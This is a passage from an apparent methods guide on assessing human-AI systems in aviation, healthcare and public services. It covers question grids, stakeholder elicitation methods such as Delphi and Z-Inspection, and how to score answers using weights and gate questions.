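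Several of its published rows also show how wording can go wrong. One begins "Does the human trust the AI, but not over-trust it?" and then adds the question of whether users learn to recognise the AI's malfunctions and bad judgements. The recorded answer is yes. According to the justification, however, pilots and controllers avoided over-trusting the assistants because they knew these were prototypes, but nobody had taught them to recognise malfunctions. The second half of the requirement was therefore unmet, and the first half may not hold once the assistants are finished products. Another row covers whether the project team includes experts in safety, security and several other fields. The answer is again yes, although security was outside the project's scope.

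A "yes" can also indicate a problem. When Kirwan asked whether any roles would be new or disappear, the answer was yes because the startle assistant FOCUS is meant for a cockpit with one pilot instead of two. Counting yeses as successes therefore gives a meaningless total. A third problem is that the published extract gives a single answer for three systems. The answer to whether users can change the AI's parameters is a mixture of "no" and "to be decided", even though pilots could change the priorities of one of the three, an assistant for choosing an alternative airport.

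Each question should cover only one fact and have its favourable answer marked, and each system should have its own row. Questions containing "and" should be checked in case they cover more than one fact.

### How existing grids differ

In 2020, the European Commission's expert group turned its seven requirements for trustworthy AI into a self-assessment tool, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI). Because ALTAI is meant for any AI system, it covers topics from privacy to environmental effects, but each team has to work out what a term such as "human oversight" means in its own control tower or hospital ward.

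Kirwan's set is narrower but more detailed. Its 165 requirements fall into eight areas. The largest is "sense-making", or how people and the AI keep track of what is happening and why. The others are human-centred design, roles and responsibilities, communication, teamworking, errors and failures, competencies and training, and organisational readiness. The set shares 51 requirements with EASA's guidance, and many of the rest concern topics outside the regulator's current focus, such as staffing and well-being. HAIQU has the same eight areas but 180 requirements, and it selects questions according to the system's readiness and level of automation.

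The Safety Scanning Tool, which Stroeve and colleagues include in their toolbox, covers the wider operation. It has 108 questions on 22 "safety fundamentals" in four groups: regulation, safety management, operational safety and safety architecture. Respondents answer yes, partially or no, and must justify each answer in writing. The tool then shows which fundamentals need more attention, and a safety analyst interprets the result. Its questions date from around 2010 and mostly concern the effects of any change, for example on procedures or staffing. That makes it useful for an early concept, but it cannot determine whether a design is acceptable.

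Two grids from outside aviation use different kinds of answers. *Assessing human factors in AI adoption by employees* (Azzini, Baroni and Celino) combines existing psychological scales into a questionnaire for people who work with AI. Employees rate their own workload, the system's usefulness and ease of use, their trust in it, and their worries about being replaced. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the written policies in which 12 AI companies describe how they will manage catastrophic risks.

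| Grid | Structure | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| ALTAI | Seven requirements for trustworthy AI | Mostly yes or no, from the organisation itself |
| Kirwan's set | 165 requirements in eight areas | Yes, no, not applicable or to be decided, with a justification |
| HAIQU | 180 requirements in the same eight areas | Met, not met or to be developed, with the design team's response |
| Safety Scanning Tool | 108 questions on 22 fundamentals | Yes, partially or no, with a written justification |
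| Azzini and colleagues | Scales for workload, usability, acceptance and perceptions of AI | Employees' ratings of their own experience |
| Stelling and colleagues | 65 criteria in four risk management areas | Seven steps from 0% to 100%, with quotations, reasons and suggested improvements |

The Safety Scanning Tool includes "partially" as an answer so that users don't have to choose yes or no for a half-finished arrangement, but two people may draw the line in different places. More steps give more room for disagreement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between "partially addressed" (25%) and "moderately addressed" (50%) is not always sharp. Describing a specific situation for each answer, as the third-party assurance grid does for stakeholder involvement, helps more than adding steps.

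For the hospital alert, HAIQU is probably the best starting point, because a nurse who receives a warning is in a similar position to a controller who receives advice. The assessors would have to replace the aviation terms and add questions about patients, who are affected by the system but never use it. They could then use ALTAI to check for forgotten topics, such as privacy or differences between groups of patients.

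### Choosing questions for a particular system

Few systems need every question. Kirwan matches the areas to the technology readiness levels, though the boundaries are not strict. At levels 1 and 2, the main question is who will be in charge. Early prototypes exist at levels 3 and 4, so a team can examine how people will understand and communicate with the AI. Levels 5 and 6 add realistic simulations and closer study of errors and failures. Questions about training, staffing and workforce acceptance mostly come at levels 7 to 9. However, staffing is worth raising earlier, because a plan that needs more people than the organisation can hire may end the project.

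Other questions apply only at certain levels of automation. Asking whether the human has the last word in a negotiation makes sense only if the AI can negotiate, which normally means level 2B or above, and asking whether a person gets enough information when the AI suddenly hands back control makes sense only if the AI had control. The hospital alert supports decisions that nurses and doctors make, so neither question applies to it. For the runway assistant ISA, at level 2A and readiness levels 5 to 6, the selection left 95 of HAIQU's 180 requirements.

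A question that doesn't apply is different from one that can't be answered yet. If the hospital alert has no voice control, questions about speech recognition are *not applicable* unless the design changes. Whether night staff will get refresher training does apply, but it may be *not yet answerable* at an early stage. A *not applicable* answer needs a reason, and a *not yet answerable* one needs an owner and a date or readiness level at which someone will ask again.

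*Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* blurs this difference by allowing "not applicable" to mean "not applicable for now". This is risky because people have little reason to return to a question marked "not applicable". It can also make a system look better than it is. Suppose a team answers 100 questions, 60 favourably and 10 unfavourably, and marks the other 30 "not applicable". The system appears to meet 60 of 70 requirements, or 86%. If 20 of those 30 questions were still waiting for an answer, the team has shown that the system meets only 60 of 90, or 67%.

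A team may also answer "to be decided" when it already knows something relevant. One published row has this answer to the question of whether the level of autonomy changes during use, and who or what changes it. Yet the justification explains what triggers each of the three assistants and how users can ignore it or switch it off. An assessor should read the justifications before accepting any of the short answers.

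### What a review of the startle assistant produced

Kirwan applied the set to FOCUS in a review with its design team. Such reviews typically took a full day. FOCUS was still a prototype, so the team could not answer many of the questions about training and organisational readiness, and it judged some others not applicable.

The review raised 27 issues for the designers to consider as possible changes or to test in the next simulations. Some were about the display, such as how a pilot can tell whether the assistant is on. Others were about the pilot's work in an emergency. FOCUS directs attention to one instrument at a time, so the team had to consider how the pilot would keep an overview of the situation, and whether the assistant could interfere with the cockpit's other alerts. The team also considered spoken guidance, ways to measure workload, pilots' trust in the assistant, and whether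 to adapt it to individual pilots. It also discussed using a HAZOP study.

The review led to a number of refinements, and finding 27 issues in a day is a good result. It is less clear how much the grid contributed. The account comes from the person who developed the questions, and the review was not compared with an ordinary design meeting of the same length. Pilots in the first simulations had already suggested some improvements, including a voice to back up the visual guidance. The number of issues also doesn't measure their importance, since an unclear on/off indicator and a missed emergency alert each count as one. A fairer trial would give the same prototype to two similar teams, one with the grid and one without, and have independent experts rate the severity of the problems each team finds.

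### Testing the grid itself

People may misunderstand a question grid, skip parts of it, or use it in unintended ways, just as they may with the systems it assesses. A pilot with a few respondents will reveal many of these problems. The assessors can ask each respondent to restate a question in their own words before answering it. If a nurse takes "override the system" to mean silencing the alarm and an engineer takes it to mean switching off the software, the question needs rewriting.

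Two people should also complete the grid separately for the same system. Stelling and colleagues had one researcher make the first assessment in each area and two others review it, and they continued until few disagreements remained. This is a sensible way to improve the final result, but it doesn't show how often two people working independently would agree before any revision, which the grid's writers need to know.

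Another useful test is to apply the grid to a past failure, such as the injured shoulder case described earlier. A grid for that hospital should include a question that would have shown that the surgeon was relying on a report without the images. If every answer would have been favourable, the grid is incomplete.

Experts can help remove irrelevant questions. In a common procedure, each expert rates each question from 1 (not relevant) to 4 (highly relevant). The *content validity index* of a question is the proportion of experts who rate it 3 or 4. If five of six do so, the index is 0.83. A widely used rule of thumb is to require at least 0.78 when there are six or more experts, and full agreement when there are five or fewer. The ratings below are again invented.

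| Question for the hospital alert | Ratings of 3 or 4 | Index | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can nurses name the reading that set off the warning? | 6 of 6 | 1.00 | Keep it |
| Do nurses notice when vital signs arrive late? | 5 of 6 | 0.83 | Keep it, and ask the sixth expert why |
| Can temporary nurses log in on their first shift? | 4 of 6 | 0.67 | Discuss it, then rewrite or remove it |
| Has the supplier published research on the model? | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | Probably remove it |

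With only six experts, a question can pass by chance. If each expert tossed a coin to decide whether a question was relevant, at least five would say yes in 7 of the 64 possible outcomes, or about 11% of the time. In a grid of 165 questions, about 18 would pass. The experts' backgrounds also matter. If the four experts who value the question about temporary nurses work on wards and the other two are software engineers, removing it would be a mistake.

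The index can't reveal missing questions, because the experts rate only the questions they are given. To find them, the assessors can make a table with the critical scenarios down one side and the questions along the top, and mark which questions are relevant to which scenarios. They then need to write a new question for any scenario without a mark, and can consider removing unmarked questions unless those come from a law or an acceptance criterion.

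The same table helps to find double counting, where one fact is credited more than once. In the HAIQU review of ISA, the design team answered yes to whether the AI can notify controllers who misunderstand it, and yes to whether it can notify them of their errors. Both answers relied largely on the same blinking display, so both are wrong if controllers don't notice the blinking. Azzini and colleagues had this problem in mind when they put together their questionnaire, and considered each scale's length and its overlap with others.

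The number of questions is worth checking. *Human Factors Requirements for Human-AI Teaming in Aviation* states a total of 165 requirements, although its 17 categories and subcategories add up to 167. The difference is harmless there, but it would affect any percentage calculated from the grid.

### Do checklists measure quality?

A common objection to such grids is that they record whether a process exists but not whether it works. ALTAI includes a question on whether the organisation has procedures to prevent users from relying too much on the AI. One hospital could answer yes because it emails every nurse advice to "use clinical judgement", and another because it trains nurses by showing them wrong warnings and measuring how many they catch. Both hospitals get the same result unless someone examines their procedures.

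Azzini and colleagues rejected ALTAI as "too qualitative and generic" for their purposes and chose numerical scales instead. This is a fair criticism of ALTAI as a measuring instrument, but a precise rating of trust doesn't establish that the trust is deserved. Employees may rate their trust in an AI at six out of seven even if the AI is untrustworthy.

Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they assess whether commitments are present, not how good they are. A company can get credit for defining the level of dangerous capability at which it will act, even if that level is too high to be useful. It can also get credit for promising an outside audit and then choose auditors who lack expertise or independence. Companies may also break their commitments. The paper cites xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (a document describing a model and its test results) despite a commitment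 to share evaluation results.

Scores may also depend on who knows the questions. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI, the organisation behind the assessment, had helped write the framework of G42, which came third of the 12 companies. A company advised by people who know the criteria will probably mention more of what the assessors look for, whether or not it manages its risks any better.

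Stelling and colleagues defend their approach by arguing that judging quality would require internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work, which outsiders rarely have. The frameworks are also supposed to let the public hold companies to account, so a missing commitment is a failing even if the company does good work in private. Firm promises score higher than phrases such as "we may consider", and readers can check each judgement against the published quotations and reasons. The comparison also shows what is feasible, so if one company has already made a detailed commitment, the others will find it harder to call it impractical.

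Kirwan's results suggest a different defence, that a grid is valuable for the discussion it starts. The design teams found the questions useful and sometimes provocative, and the review of FOCUS led to changes that a score alone would not have produced. This defence is convincing for a team that wants to improve its design, but much less so when a supplier completes the grid alone to win a contract, because nobody involved has a reason to press for a better answer.

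The objection is therefore right about favourable answers and weaker about unfavourable ones. If a hospital has no procedure for reporting wrong warnings, the assessor has found a problem without further measurement, whereas if it has one, the assessor knows only that there is a procedure to examine. Even a question about performance can get a weak answer. Kirwan's extract answers yes for all three assistants when asked whether people can detect the AI's errors, because participants noticed mistakes that happened to occur in simulations. More than a year later, Stroeve and colleagues wrote that controllers' ability to detect ISA's errors still had to be tested.

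Assessors can reduce the problem by following each question about presence with one about results.

| Does it exist? | Does it work? |
|---|---|
| Do nurses receive training on the system's errors? | After the training, how many of ten wrong warnings do they recognise in a simulation? |
| Does someone monitor the number of false alarms? | When did the monitoring last lead to a change, and did false alarms then fall? |
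| Can nurses report a problem with the system? | Of the last 20 reports, how many led to a reply within a week? |

The questions on the right take longer to answer, and some need a simulation or several months of records. A team with limited time should use them first where a wrong answer could contribute to a critical scenario. For the hospital alert, that means testing whether nurses recognise wrong warnings before checking how quickly someone replies to their reports.

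## Collecting answers from stakeholders

Once the questions are ready, the assessors should put each one to people with direct experience of its subject. The developers know which data the model learned from, but may never have spent a night on a ward. Even the hospital's head of nursing, who knows how many nurses should be on each night shift, may not know what those nurses do with a warning that appears while they are helping another patient.

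### Who should answer which questions

The table assigns some questions about the hospital alert to five groups.

| Group | Ask them about | Don't rely on them for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | The training data, test results, known errors and planned updates | How nurses use the warnings on a busy night |
| Operators (nurses and doctors) | What they do when a warning appears, which warnings they ignore, and how they work around problems | How often the system misses patients, since nobody may have noticed |
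| Managers | Staffing, training, budgets, and who is responsible after an error | Whether staff follow the written procedure |
| Affected people (patients and relatives) | What staff told them about the system, which harms worry them most, and whether anyone listened when they raised a concern | The accuracy of the model |
| Outside experts | Failures of similar systems, and whether the evidence supports the other groups' answers | The ward's informal habits |

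Assessors should put some questions to more than one group. For example, if they ask who responds to a warning during a shift handover, the ward manager may say that the outgoing nurse does, because the procedure requires it, while the nurses may say that it depends on who is standing nearer the screen. Both answers can be honest, but an assessor who asked only the manager would record a favourable answer and miss the difference between the two, which is itself a finding.

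### Four ways to collect answers

| Format | Cost | Candour | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual form | Low | Good if anonymous, poor if a manager collects it | People misread questions, skip them or copy earlier answers |
| Interview | One or two hours per person, plus the analysis | Often good if the interviewer is independent | The interviewer asks leading questions, or people misremember |
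| Workshop | Half a day or more for everyone at once | Poor on sensitive topics when managers are present | The group follows its most senior or most talkative member |
| Delphi-style rounds | Weeks or months | Good, because answers are private | People drop out, or the organisers mistake agreement for truth |

Forms suit simple facts, such as which version of the software a ward uses. An interviewer can follow up a vague answer by asking about the last time something happened. In a workshop, people can correct and complete each other's accounts. For example, a nurse might mention that vital signs often arrive late, and an engineer might then realise that the system treats the old values as current.

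In a *Delphi* study, participants answer privately and give their reasons. The organisers send everyone an anonymous summary, participants revise their answers, and the process repeats until the answers settle or it is clear that they won't. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) explains that anonymity is essential because it prevents the most senior participant from setting the answer in the first round. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a large recent example, 272 experts took part in three rounds between September and November 2025. After each of the first two rounds, they saw charts of everyone's ratings and the reasons for them. Some questions also let them choose "Don't know". Any question grid should include this option if respondents might otherwise guess.

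Collecting answers takes a lot of skilled people's time. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), a single model of ransomware attacks required 50 estimates from each expert, each with a range and reasons, and the rounds took weeks or months. According to *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025), some studies lost more than 90% of their participants. If those who disagree are the most likely to leave, the remaining panel will look more united than the original panel was.

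*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses a shorter variant, the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). Experts each make a private estimate, discuss the results as a group, and then each make a second estimate. They don't have to agree or change their minds. The discussion clears up misunderstandings, but it can also let senior people influence the others.

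Suppose six people at the hospital privately estimate how many of ten correct warnings during a handover will lead a nurse to examine the patient within ten minutes. Three nurses answer 4, 5 and 5, while the ward manager, a senior doctor and a developer answer 9, 8 and 9. In a workshop where the doctor speaks first, the group might settle on 8 and nobody would learn of the nurses' doubts. Private answers reveal the gap, so the group can discuss the reason for it. Perhaps the outgoing nurse has often logged out by the time a warning appears. The discussion has worked if the manager changes 9 to 5 after hearing this, but if the nurses all move to 8 without giving a new reason, they are probably deferring to the doctor.

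Even a well-run Delphi study shows only what experts agree on, according to *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments*. Replacing the experts with a language model makes the process cheaper, but the model's answers may not match theirs. *Scalable Delphi* (2026) cites 2024 work by Mueller and colleagues in which models' ratings of scenarios matched people's only moderately and were too positive. Today's models are much better, but they still lack the knowledge that the ward's staff have never written down.

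A sensible combination for the hospital alert is a form for collecting facts, private interviews with nurses, and a workshop on the critical scenarios. Delphi-style rounds are worth the effort only for a few important numbers that nobody can measure yet.

### Z-Inspection and the cardiac arrest system

*Z-Inspection* is a method for assessing AI systems mainly through workshops with experts from many fields. It began when computer scientists tried to apply the EU's ethics guidelines to a real system, according to *Lessons Learned from Assessing Trustworthy AI in Practice* (Vetter, Amann and colleagues, 2023). They could judge the technology but not the medical and ethical questions, so they brought in doctors, lawyers and philosophers.

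*On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare* (Zicari, Brusseau and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to an AI that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen. Dispatchers there had failed to recognise about a quarter of cardiac arrests outside hospital. Each minute without resuscitation lowers the chance of survival by roughly 10%. The AI turns the conversation into text, looks for patterns in the questions and answers, and displays an alert if they suggest a cardiac arrest. The dispatcher can act on the alert or ignore it. The emergency service put the system into regular use in autumn 2020.

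During set-up, the assessors check for conflicts of interest, assemble a team and decide what the assessment will cover. In Copenhagen, they excluded the company that had built the AI, because it had a commercial interest. They included the emergency service's researchers, who had specified the system, supplied the training data and run its clinical trial. Two of these researchers also co-wrote the assessment, which Zicari and colleagues describe as a self-assessment done jointly with independent experts.

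Looking back on five assessments, Vetter and colleagues recommend a team of 10 to 20 people. They list representatives of the people affected by the system among the necessary roles, but their sample team of 15 has none. It includes three technical experts, two ethicists, two lawyers and one representative of the users.

The **Assess** phase starts with *socio-technical scenarios*, which describe the system's purpose, the people involved, what they expect, and the setting. In the terms used earlier, these are closer to use cases than to scenarios. For example, the Copenhagen team recorded that callers want instructions they can follow, that the company wants satisfied customers, and that relatives may look for someone to hold responsible if the patient dies.

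The experts then describe problems in their own words before matching them to the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. In Copenhagen, about 30 people worked in four groups so that no single view could dominate. They merged their findings into ten issues and nine tensions between values.

Merging the answers is difficult. In a later assessment of an AI that examines lung images, more than 40 experts identified over 50 issues. Different groups had described the same problem in different words and matched it to different requirements, so the team wrote software to find descriptions with similar meanings. The Copenhagen report also seems inconsistent. It describes workshops in which dispatchers helped design the alert, but one of the ten issues it lists is that dispatchers had no part in designing the system. Perhaps they influenced only the alert's appearance. This would have been easier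 to resolve if the report had noted who supplied each statement.

The last task in this phase is to check claims against evidence. Vetter and colleagues found that a system's owners tended to control the account of how it would affect people, so they ask owners for precise claims and evidence for each one. The Copenhagen assessors left this task for a later paper, but the published evidence is enough for a rough check. Most of it comes from the randomised trial by Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*.

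| Claim | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The AI recognises more cardiac arrests than dispatchers do | In 169,049 calls, it recognised 85.0% of them and dispatchers 77.5% | Supported, but over 80% of its alerts were false |
| The AI is faster | It was about 20 seconds faster on average in the trial | Supported |
| Dispatchers recognise more cardiac arrests when they see its alerts | They recognised 93.1% with alerts and 90.5% without, a difference that could be due to chance | Not established |
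| The AI works equally well for all callers | Workshop participants reported more missed cases among callers with a heavy dialect or no Danish | Doubtful |
| More patients survive | Nobody had studied this | Unknown |

The third row should be interpreted with caution. The comparison included only confirmed cardiac arrests that the AI had detected, and dispatchers without alerts already recognised 90.5% of these. Even perfect performance would have added only 9.5 percentage points, less than the 10-point difference that Blomberg and colleagues had sized the trial to detect. The result is compatible with anything from a slight loss to a gain of about seven points. It is more discouraging that alerts did not make dispatchers faster. They took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise a cardiac arrest with or without them.

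In the Resolve stage, the assessors make recommendations and look for ways to deal with the tensions. In a *true dilemma*, two values conflict under any design, so the system's owners should decide openly which value to favour and explain why. A *dilemma in practice* comes from the features of a particular system, so a technical change may help. A *false dilemma* has a solution that satisfies both values.

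One tension in Copenhagen was between leaving dispatchers free to ignore alerts and saving as many people as possible. Another was between safety and efficiency, since false alarms use up ambulances that other patients may need. The assessors classed the second as a true dilemma but did not quantify it. As a rough estimate from the trial data, dispatchers who acted on every alert would have recognised 54 more cardiac arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances (a 2.7% increase), or about 28 for each additional cardiac arrest recognised. It is much easier for an emergency service to debate whether this is worthwhile than to debate "safety versus efficiency".

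### What the assessors could not establish

The assessors could not examine the AI itself because the company kept the details secret and the team had chosen to have no direct contact with the company. They received anonymised call data and used it to reproduce the trial's main result. They did not determine whether the system complied with the law, but they were told that it lacked European medical device certification and advised the emergency service to check whether certification was required. They found no justification for the chosen balance between missed cases and false alarms. The emergency service's researchers told them that studying survival would take either about eight years or a trial across several centres.

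The most important unanswered question was why the alerts made so little difference. Zicari and colleagues offer several hypotheses, including lack of trust, too many false alarms, and an alert that was too easy to overlook. Their first recommendation is written as if the trial had shown that lack of trust affected its outcome, but the trial did not measure trust. Amann, Vetter and colleagues (2022), in *To explain or not to explain?*, more carefully call it a possible cause. Their account of the four workshops lists the researchers behind the system and experts in medicine, computer science and social science, but mentions no dispatchers. An easy way to start testing the hypotheses would have been to interview ten dispatchers privately, each about one alert they had ignored.

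The remedy depends on the cause. The first recommendation was to show dispatchers which words had triggered an alert. But Amann and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations did not make people more likely to follow an AI and sometimes made its errors harder to spot. If false alarms are the cause, raising the alert threshold might help more.

*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response* (Sujan, Thimbleby and colleagues, 2022) is the protocol for a study in Wales that took a different approach to a similar system. The plan was to interview people in the ambulance service about the system's safety and then develop a structured safety case. Two of the six authors worked for Corti, which developed the AI. Including the developer probably gives assessors better access to technical details, but it also makes it more important for someone else to judge the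 answers.

Z-Inspection is much better at raising questions than at answering them, partly because its experts are unpaid volunteers. Vetter and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the people for code reviews or security tests, and that earlier teams had no specialists in how people interact with machines. The main open question in Copenhagen required that expertise.

### Interviews by role

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, whose grid appeared earlier, relies on separate interviews conducted by an outsider. The framework has four parts.

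The first is a *responsibility matrix*. Its rows are six roles: leaders, designers, developers, deployers (who test the system and fit it into existing work), end-users and affected communities. Its columns are the stages of a system's life, from the first idea to monitoring. Each cell records how much responsibility a role has at that stage. The levels are blank in the published version because they vary between projects, so the assessor and the organisation must fill them in. An empty row for nurses would be an early sign that nobody had planned to involve them.

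The matrix guides the second part, the interviews. Leaders have to describe the alternatives to AI they considered. Designers have to explain how they turned a real problem into a technical one, and developers have to explain how they chose their performance measures. Everyone also answers some of the same questions, such as who should own the key decisions. The assessor can compare these answers to find decisions that two people think they own, or that nobody thinks they own.

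The third part is the grid, called a *maturity matrix*, with four levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading". It has separate grades for the process and its outcome, because a team can plan carefully how an AI will fit into people's work and still build one that doesn't fit. The fourth part is a report template with recommendations and one of four overall grades. The lowest grade means the assessor did not get enough access to judge the system. This is useful because an organisation that withholds documents should not receive the same grade as one that provides them and does badly.

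*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* reports two trials. In the first, four employees of a large company discussed a tool for tagging business documents, which the company had already withdrawn. They revealed that leaders had pushed for the project to show that the company was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The designer said they had ended up "building something that no one was asking for".

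The second trial involved seven people at a public agency testing a tool for allocating housing assistance. Three of them were end-users. One wanted to know how the tool's output affected people in need of housing, but had no way to find out. This person also struggled with the questions, wondered whether the answers had helped, and thought people seeking housing might not understand the questions at all.

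The interviews uncovered problems that a test of the model would have missed. But the researchers used the first trial to develop the framework, so only the second tested it. In both trials, they did not interview anyone affected by the systems or collect data, performance results or documents. The framework requires such materials, so an assessor following it strictly might have had to give both systems the lowest grade. The researchers also did not compare their interviews with simpler ones.

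The researchers then asked six experts in auditing and governance to review the framework. Most found it comprehensive and thought professionals could learn it easily. Three warned that assessors might judge the same system differently, or lack the necessary skills or information. Another concern was that companies would have little reason to give outsiders access. The experts gave these opinions after a ten-minute presentation, and none had used the framework on a real system. The research received funding from PricewaterhouseCoopers, an accounting firm that sells assurance services.

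### A shared record for engineers and regulators

Even honest answers are of limited use if readers interpret them differently. An engineer may regard 99% accuracy as excellent. *Designing a Boundary Negotiating Artifact for Collaborative Socio-Technical Sense-Making* (Landa-Oregi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2026) points out that this may be good enough for a security camera, but not for a car that has to detect pedestrians.

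One tool supports the *regulatory sandboxes* that the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests an AI system under a regulator's supervision and guidance. The tool gives the company, technical experts and the regulator one shared record. The record starts with a description of the system's purpose, users, data and human oversight. The participants then choose tests and checklists from a catalogue, see the results on a shared dashboard, and add comments. A tamper-proof log records what they did, and the tool generates a report at the end.

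The team presented successive versions to visitors at technology events and to participants in a workshop. Of the first ten people who saw the concept, only those with technical backgrounds really understood it. When the team showed a working prototype to about 100 people, many of them regulators or innovators, the feedback was that it was still too technical. The team then added the initial description of the system and the checklists, which some people can complete without technical skills. People from all three groups received the third version well.

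This is encouraging, but Landa-Oregi and colleagues relied on reactions to demonstrations, and nobody has yet used the tool in a live sandbox. A harder test would be to give an engineer and a regulator the same results and have each write down what they mean for the system's use. If their accounts differ, the dashboard has not given them a shared understanding. The tool also has no separate place for operators or affected people, so for the hospital alert, an assessor would have to add nurses and patients to the record.

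### How answers go wrong

A design team has information that nobody else has, but it has reasons to see its product favourably. Warning signs of bias are that nearly all the team's answers are positive, that its evidence consists of plans, and that users answer the same questions less favourably. Excluding the team would lose too much information, so it is better to have operators answer the overlapping questions separately and let somebody outside the project decide the verdicts.

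Deference to seniority is hard to see in the minutes of a meeting, which may record only that everyone agreed. It shows when people's private answers differ from what they say in the group, or when they move towards a senior colleague's view without a new reason. The assessors should collect written answers before any discussion, ask the most senior person to speak last, and interview nurses without their managers present.

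People may also agree sincerely without evidence. Ten employees may all say that staff trust the system because they all heard so in the same presentation. The assessor can ask each of them how they know and record whether they saw it themselves, heard it from someone or assumed it. If nobody saw it, the grid should list the answer as an opinion, however many people share it. In the cardiac arrest case, this would have kept lack of trust on the list of things to investigate.

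Assessors can see who is missing by comparing the people who answered with those named in the use case. The Copenhagen researchers had not involved callers in the design, partly because callers never see the alert. But a caller who speaks little Danish has an interest in whether the AI understands the call. Assessors should recruit affected people early, pay them for their time, and ask about their experience in everyday language. "What happened after you applied for housing?" is easier to answer than a question about "problem formulation". If no affected person is available, an advocate may be able to help. Otherwise, assessors should leave the question open rather than have staff guess what patients think.

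The hardest questions concern failures that nobody has seen yet. A nurse may say, "I would notice if the system missed a patient", without ever having been in that situation. The word "would" suggests that the nurse is predicting rather than remembering, as does the lack of an example when the assessor asks for one. The assessor can make the question more concrete by describing a scenario, such as a patient who gets worse at 3 a.m. while the screen shows no warning. The assessor can then ask how many of ten such patients nurses would notice in time, starting with the lowest and highest plausible numbers before asking for a best guess. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* uses such ranges, which can reduce overconfidence. The answer is still a prediction, and the grid should label it as one until somebody has tested it in a simulation. If a nurse gives a wide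 range, such as "between three and eight", this scenario should be among the first the assessors test.

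## Scoring the answers and combining the scores

A finished grid may contain dozens of answers, some based on recordings and others on predictions, and someone has to use them to decide whether the system is good enough. Most teams start by scoring each answer and averaging the scores, which is easy but can hide the most important failures.

### Scales, weights and averages

"Yes", "partly" and "no" form an *ordinal scale*, which means that the answers have an order but no fixed distance between them. A team that scores them as 1, 0.5 and 0 is adding the distances itself. The usual way to combine the numbers is a weighted mean:

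score = (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ)

Here x₁ is the number for the first answer, w₁ is the weight of the first question, and n is the number of questions.

In an invented example, an AI system advises on and applies chlorine doses at a waterworks while an operator supervises. Twenty questions apply to it, each with a weight of 1. The answers are "yes" to 16, "partly" to 2 and "no" to 2, so the score is (16 + 2 × 0.5) / 20 = 0.85. If the team also counts five inapplicable questions as "yes", the score rises to 22 / 25 = 0.88, although the system is no better. The team should leave such questions out of the calculation.

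Questions marked "not yet answerable" have to stay in the total. With three of them, the score would be 17 / 23 = 0.74 if all three turned out to be "no" and 20 / 23 = 0.87 if all three were "yes". The team should report this range. If the pass mark is 0.80, the team doesn't yet know whether the system passes.

Averaging also assumes that the step from "no" to "partly" is worth as much as the step from "partly" to "yes". Suppose a rival system gets 14 "yes" answers, 6 "partly" answers and 0 "no" answers. The table shows how the comparison depends on the value given to "partly".

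| Value of "partly" | First system (16 yes, 2 partly, 2 no) | Rival (14 yes, 6 partly) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 0.7 | 0.87 | 0.91 |

Researchers rarely question this assumption. *Analyzing ordinal data with metric models* surveyed articles in three psychology journals that mentioned Likert scales, on which people rate how far they agree with a statement. Every article that analysed ordinal data treated the steps as equal, which can produce false differences and hide real ones. Stelling and colleagues openly chose unequal steps for their scale for AI companies' safety policies (0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%) to separate a missing commitment from a barely mentioned one. *AI Harmonics* (2025) argues for only ranking the severity of AI harms, since the distances between psychological, financial and physical harms may have no meaningful size.

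Weights determine how far good answers to some questions can make up for bad answers to others. If one question has a weight of 3 and the others have a weight of 1, three good answers elsewhere can make up for a bad answer to it. A question's weight should depend on how much better the best answer is than the worst, although people often base it on how important the topic sounds. Privacy is important, but if every system under consideration already meets strict privacy law, the remaining differences may deserve little weight.

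*Decoding Beyond the Algorithm* (Koster, 2024) used a more careful method to weight the criteria for AI systems that detect financial fraud. Participants picked the most and least important criteria, then compared all the others with those two. The method includes a check for inconsistent answers. Priorities differed between stakeholder groups, even though their representatives all came from one firm, PricewaterhouseCoopers. Real regulators and customers might well disagree more.

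### Gate questions

In the waterworks example, the two "no" answers were to whether operators notice wrong advice and whether they can take over in time. Operators are supposed to prevent harm if the system recommends a dangerous dose, and these answers mean that they may fail. Averaging the scores wrongly lets a clear display and an up-to-date manual make up for this risk.

Failing a *gate question* blocks approval, whatever the other scores are. The table shows the results of applying different rules to the 20 answers, with a pass mark of 0.80.

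| Rule | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.85 | Pass |
| Equal weights, with five inapplicable questions counted as "yes" | 0.88 | Pass |
| A weight of 3 for each of the two failed questions | 0.71 | Fail |
| A weight of 3 for each, after adding 20 easy questions with the answer "yes" | 0.84 | Pass |
| The two failed questions are gates | Two gates failed | Fail |

Adding enough easy questions cancels the effect of a higher weight, but a gate still works however long the grid becomes. Stroeve and colleagues apply the same principle to whole performance areas, so one clearly unacceptable area keeps the design at its current readiness level.

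Legal requirements and the last defences in critical scenarios are good candidates for gates. There should be only a few gates, because assessments contain errors. If each gate had a 5% chance of wrongly failing a good system, and the errors were independent, four gates would stop that system 19% of the time and 20 gates would stop it 64% of the time. A failed gate should therefore lead to a closer look at the evidence before anyone abandons the project.

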